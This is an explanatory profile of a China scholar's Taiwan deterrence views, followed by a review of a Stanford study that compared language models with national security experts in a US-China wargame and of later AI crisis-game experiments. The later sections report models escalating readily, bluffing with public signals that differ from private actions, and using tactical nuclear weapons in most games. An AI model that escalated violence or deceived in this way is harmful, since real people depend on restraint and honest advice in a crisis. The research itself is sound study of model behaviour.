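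In *The Taiwan Tightrope*, Yoder and Mastro (2025) argued more generally that deterrence can fail if the United States does so little that China thinks it can win quickly, or so much that China decides force is the only way left to unify. They recommended moving bombers, submarines and antiship missiles closer to Taiwan, with as little publicity as possible until the weapons were in place. They also wanted Washington to criticize Taiwan's leaders in public when they seemed to move toward independence, as President George W. Bush did in 2003. They argued that Taiwan should mainly receive weapons that depend on continued American support, so that Beijing would not fear that Taiwan was confident enough to declare independence on its own.

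Two months earlier, Mastro testified to senators that permission to base forces in allied countries and fly over them mattered more than how much those countries spent on defense. Under a 1960 agreement, for example, the United States must consult Japan before using bases there for combat operations elsewhere, so it cannot count on using them in a war over Taiwan. She wanted clearer guarantees from Japan, permanent bases in the Philippines, and South Korea's consent to use the 28,500 American personnel stationed there in a conflict with China. She recommended offering allies benefits in private, because public demands make it harder for democratic governments to agree.

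She was tougher on Taiwan, which she thought needed to be able to hold off a landing for 30 days, until American forces could arrive in large numbers. She wanted it to raise defense spending from about 2.45% of GDP to at least the American level of 3.4%, partly to show it was serious. Elbridge Colby had called for 10% while awaiting confirmation as the Pentagon's policy chief, but that might be more than the economy could sustain, since Taiwan's entire government spent less than 14% of GDP.

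These proposals are not easy to carry out together. Mastro herself says permanent bases in the Philippines would need the legislature's approval, so the United States could hardly set them up quietly. Weapons that rely on American support may also be least useful in the first 30 days, when Taiwan would have to fight mostly alone. How serious this is depends on the kind of support, since Taiwan could stockpile spare parts and ammunition before a war but not live targeting data.

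The forces Mastro wants near Taiwan are conventional, which is consistent with her views on nuclear weapons. In 2020 she published the article "The United States Must Avoid a Nuclear Arms Race with China". APARC later summarized a report in which she argued that the United States did not need to enlarge its nuclear arsenal, despite changes in China's forces and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Mastro's position has mostly stayed the same, though its emphasis has shifted. Since at least 2021, she has wanted stronger forces near Taiwan and no change in its political status. Her view of the prospects for peaceful unification has changed. In 2021 she wrote that the Hong Kong crackdown had ended those prospects. Her later advice depends on Chinese leaders still believing that peaceful unification is possible, which is close to what her critics argued in 2021.

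### China's partners

Mastro has also written about the countries that might help China in a war, in "Sino-Russian Military Alignment and Its Implications for Global Security" (2024), "China's Agents of Chaos" (2024) and "Kim's Dangerous Liaisons" (2026), which is about North Korea's ties with Russia and China. At the Senate hearing in March 2025, she said that China and Russia might not fight side by side but were building the ability to serve as each other's "strategic rear", a source of support behind the front. This makes each of them harder to deter or to force to stop fighting. She had reviewed their relationship since 1949 and did not think Washington could separate them with inducements or by persuading one that the other was the greater threat. She thought European countries had a better chance if they penalized China economically for its ties with Russia, but said they had been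 reluctant.

### Statements in autumn 2026

Several headlines on the *In the News* page of Mastro's website come from coverage of the Taipei Security Dialogue, a conference held in Taiwan in September 2026. In one, an expert warns that China is likely to impose a limited blockade. In others, a scholar says Taiwan's defense buildup may do more to assure the United States than to deter Beijing. If both are Mastro's views, as their place on her site suggests, the point about assurance follows from her testimony that Taiwan must show it is serious before Americans risk their lives for it. The blockade warning is closer to the gradual pressure that Hass and other skeptics expected in 2021, although she had described a slow campaign then too. Her strategy would have difficulty addressing a limited blockade, because the bombers and antiship missiles she wants near Taiwan are best suited to stopping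 an invasion fleet.

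## The study of language models and human experts in a US-China wargame

Mastro's one listed publication on AI, *Human vs. Machine*, examines how language models behave in the kind of Taiwan crisis she usually writes about. She and five Stanford colleagues, Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso, Jacob Ganz, Jacquelyn Schneider and Harold Trinkunas, gave the same wargame to national security experts and to language models and compared their choices. They published the paper in October 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. The models often made the same choices as the experts, but they also differed from the experts and from each other. The researchers advised policymakers to be cautious about following AI recommendations.

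### How Mastro came to the project

The paper does not state what each author did, and its acknowledgments do not explain how Mastro, a China scholar, joined. The most likely connection is CISAC, which Mastro, Trinkunas and Lamparth all list as an affiliation. Lamparth and Corso also worked at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and Schneider and Ganz at the Hoover Institution, where Schneider directs the wargaming program. Mastro was already familiar with wargames, since one had prompted her first book, and a crisis over Taiwan is within her field.

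Mastro does not seem to have designed the game. A record in Hoover's archive, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, appears to describe the same game and lists Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas as its authors. They ran it from August 2023 to November 2024 to study how an AI-enabled weapon might affect a crisis. The comparison with language models used this game, although it was built for a different question.

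The Center for AI Safety, CISAC and the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative supported Lamparth. CISAC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for Trinkunas's work. Hoover funded Schneider, and the Bellevue Foundation supported the wargaming. The acknowledgments list no funding for Mastro.

Nothing else in Mastro's CV is about AI. The closest title is a 2023 book chapter on semiconductors and US-Taiwan cooperation, which she wrote with Kharis Templeman. The study's conclusions are therefore best attributed to the group, and they are weak evidence of her own views on AI.

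### The game

The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the players' briefing, sets the scenario in 2026. The United States promises Taiwan new missiles, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers on the island. China holds exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and Washington sends a carrier group toward the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia crowd the American ships, and the militia fires light weapons at a US helicopter, with no reported casualties.

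The American commander then asks to use a new AI system that networks the ships' defenses and selects targets. It can leave the final decision to a person or fire by itself, which makes it 25 to 30% more effective. Players act as senior officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation with China.

In the first move, each team picks from seven orders, which range from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs and include different levels of AI control. Whatever the team recommends, the president then lets the system fire by itself, and it kills Chinese militia members. In the second move, the team picks from 14 responses, such as diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an attack. Teams can choose as many actions as they like in either move.

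The researchers varied three treatments at random between teams, which made eight combinations:

- The AI system had assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85% or 95 to 99% of the time in testing.
- Its crew had either basic or extensive training.
- After the deaths, China either tried to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan or called for calm.

The conference paper covered 107 experts in 21 teams. An expanded version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024) increased the sample to 214 experts in 48 teams and added GPT-4o to the two OpenAI models already tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played 80 games per configuration, ten for each combination of treatments. A single model wrote the whole discussion among six officials, about 1,050 words per move, and then chose the team's actions. The researchers based the officials' backgrounds on the real players' survey answers.

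People and models never played against each other, and China's moves were scripted. The study therefore compares how experts and models would advise an American president. It does not test whether a model can predict what Beijing would do, which is closer to Mastro's expertise. Schneider told The Washington Times (2024) that Stanford researchers were starting to build a model of Chinese decision-making, but that it might reflect whatever was accessible on the internet rather than how China's military makes decisions.

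### How closely the models matched the experts

In the expanded version, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often experts and models chose an action. With 48 human teams, the comparison could miss a gap of 15 percentage points, and an action that almost nobody chose would count as a match. The figures are averages over all games, so a model could match the experts on an action while choosing it in different circumstances.

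With an earlier sample of 21 human teams, Lamparth and colleagues found fewer matches, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. A larger sample normally makes real differences easier to detect, so the number of matches should have fallen, if anything. It rose instead, so some of the original differences were probably due to chance.

Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, so someone choosing an AI adviser by that count would have picked it, even though it was more violent than GPT-4. The share of games in which it ordered fire on Chinese vessels was 23 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and the share in which it called up reserves or started a draft was 52 points higher. GPT-4 more often chose to defend, gather intelligence or conduct cyber operations.

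The conference paper also compared how the treatments affected experts and models. Crew training had no effect on either group, while China's behavior affected both. The weapon's accuracy affected the models, but the researchers saw only a tendency among the experts. With 21 human teams, that is weak evidence of a real difference.

In another test, the researchers left the president's priorities out of the models' briefing. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to choose each of two orders to hold fire. Avoiding escalation was one of the priorities, but it came last and protecting American lives came first, so the models may have been following the order of importance. The human teams always had the priorities, so the study cannot show whether experts would have reacted similarly.

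### Simulated teams that rarely disagreed

The simulated officials agreed with each other so much that the researchers called it "farcical harmony". In the published samples, each official usually speaks once and supports an option, and the chair then announces a consensus. The officials disagreed mainly about how far to trust the AI weapon. Telling the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help.

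The researchers then described everyone on a team as either "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", and this made no significant difference to the models' choices. As with the matches, this does not prove there was no effect. But descriptions this extreme should have had a large effect, and 80 games should have been enough to reveal it. This result is the study's most useful for anyone hoping to replace human players with models, because wargame researchers often want to know how people's backgrounds affect their decisions.

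The harmony may have come partly from the fact that one model played all six officials. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledged that giving each player a separate model might work better, and they expected more capable models to produce better discussions.

The models made more aggressive choices when they simulated a discussion than when they did not. This brought them closer to the experts' level of aggression, but they also chose more actions than the experts did. The researchers concluded from this difference that the models were not simply inventing arguments for decisions they had already reached. That is reasonable, though the length of the text might have mattered more than the arguments in it. The researchers also used these results to set the discussion length for the main comparison, which may explain some of the agreement with the experts.

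### Measuring aggression

The expanded version includes a test of whether teams acted consistently across the two moves. The table shows the chance that a team was aggressive in the second move, given what it did in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
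| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

When their first move was de-escalatory, experts avoided aggression in their second move 35% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4, 15% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. In the conference paper, GPT-4 had seemed closer to the experts than the older GPT-3.5 had, but GPT-4o did not continue that trend.

These numbers depend on a questionable definition of aggression. The researchers counted 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter". Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, so almost any substantial response to the crisis would count as aggressive. In the first move, leaving both targeting and firing to humans also counted as aggressive, although elsewhere the researchers described not using the AI weapon as passive.

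Teams could also combine the two kinds of action. In all six sample discussions, the model ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon, which counted as de-escalatory, but also took an action that counted as aggressive. How the researchers classified these mixed moves could change the results considerably.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledged that their classification was subjective, but argued that this mattered less because they used it only to compare players. The argument works if experts and models favor similar kinds of action. A model that orders more intelligence gathering will look more aggressive even if it is no more willing to fight. The figures for firing on Chinese ships are better evidence of how willing a model was to escalate.

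### The case for caution

The researchers warned against using language models as direct substitutes for human recommendations because changing the model, the instructions or the length of discussion could alter the outcome, sometimes for no obvious reason. They doubted that training on classified military data would solve this, since it would make some behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Their advice depends little on the aggression score.

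The researchers also expected governments to want these systems. Wargames with people are expensive and infrequent, whereas models can play huge numbers of games, which could help governments test ways to deter an opponent or avoid accidental escalation. They left open whether people or models would make fewer errors, which agreement with experts cannot settle because the experts could be wrong.

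### Newer models in crisis games

Newer models have long since replaced all three models in the study. In the best-known later experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

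*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. The models also bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote brief, agreeable speeches. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one.

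Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Payne cited *Human vs. Machine* for that comparison but overstated its findings. Payne wrote that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not model differences between opponents. Lamparth and colleagues found that the models were more willing to escalate in the first move, but they found no clear pattern in the second. The differences the models ignored were between players on their own team, and the models did respond to changes in China's behavior.

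*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with graduate students rather than experts. The study tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four crisis exercises, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% of the time in the second.

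Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choice about 17 to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students about that often. There seems to have been only about one student group for each role, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often, so this does not show that the models chose badly or were unusually unlike people. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models mostly justified theirs in terms of stability and cooperation.

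### Whether these games reveal anything about people

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, think games played only by language models are useful for learning about the models but not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They value wargames for how human players reason and argue under pressure. They suspect models escalate because the strategic writing they learn from is mostly about threats and resolve. They would like strategists to write more about restraint and ending wars, which is Mastro's specialty. They think AI is better used to write scenarios, analyze transcripts and help human players anticipate an adversary.

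Other researchers have gone further and let AI play the adversary. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a crisis game between NATO defense attachés and an AI-powered opponent, and described the game in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). Because people still play one side, such a game can produce evidence about how they make decisions, although their choices may depend on how realistic the opponent is.

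*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, defends a more ambitious use of language models. Its author gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises, then has it work through scenarios that include a war over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to explore possibilities rather than predict events. This is easier to defend than using models to estimate what leaders would probably do, because an unlikely scenario can still reveal a gap in a plan.

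Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that games between models are much better evidence about models than about people. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they argue that this is a good reason to run them, because leaders will increasingly make decisions with AI advice. They also question whether models are naturally prone to escalate. In their own small test, two nuclear-armed countries avoided war until the researchers told one of them to settle a border dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran only a few games and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they could not tell which feature mattered. Payne's deadlines are further evidence that the rules of a game can change how a model plays.

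*Human vs. Machine* supports Panda and Reddie's doubts about replacing human players, at least for the models it tested. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way cannot show how a decision depends on the people making it. Researchers could test fairly easily whether current models do better, since Lamparth and colleagues released their code and most of their data. But newer models may have been trained on the paper, so a closer match with the experts could partly reflect memorization.
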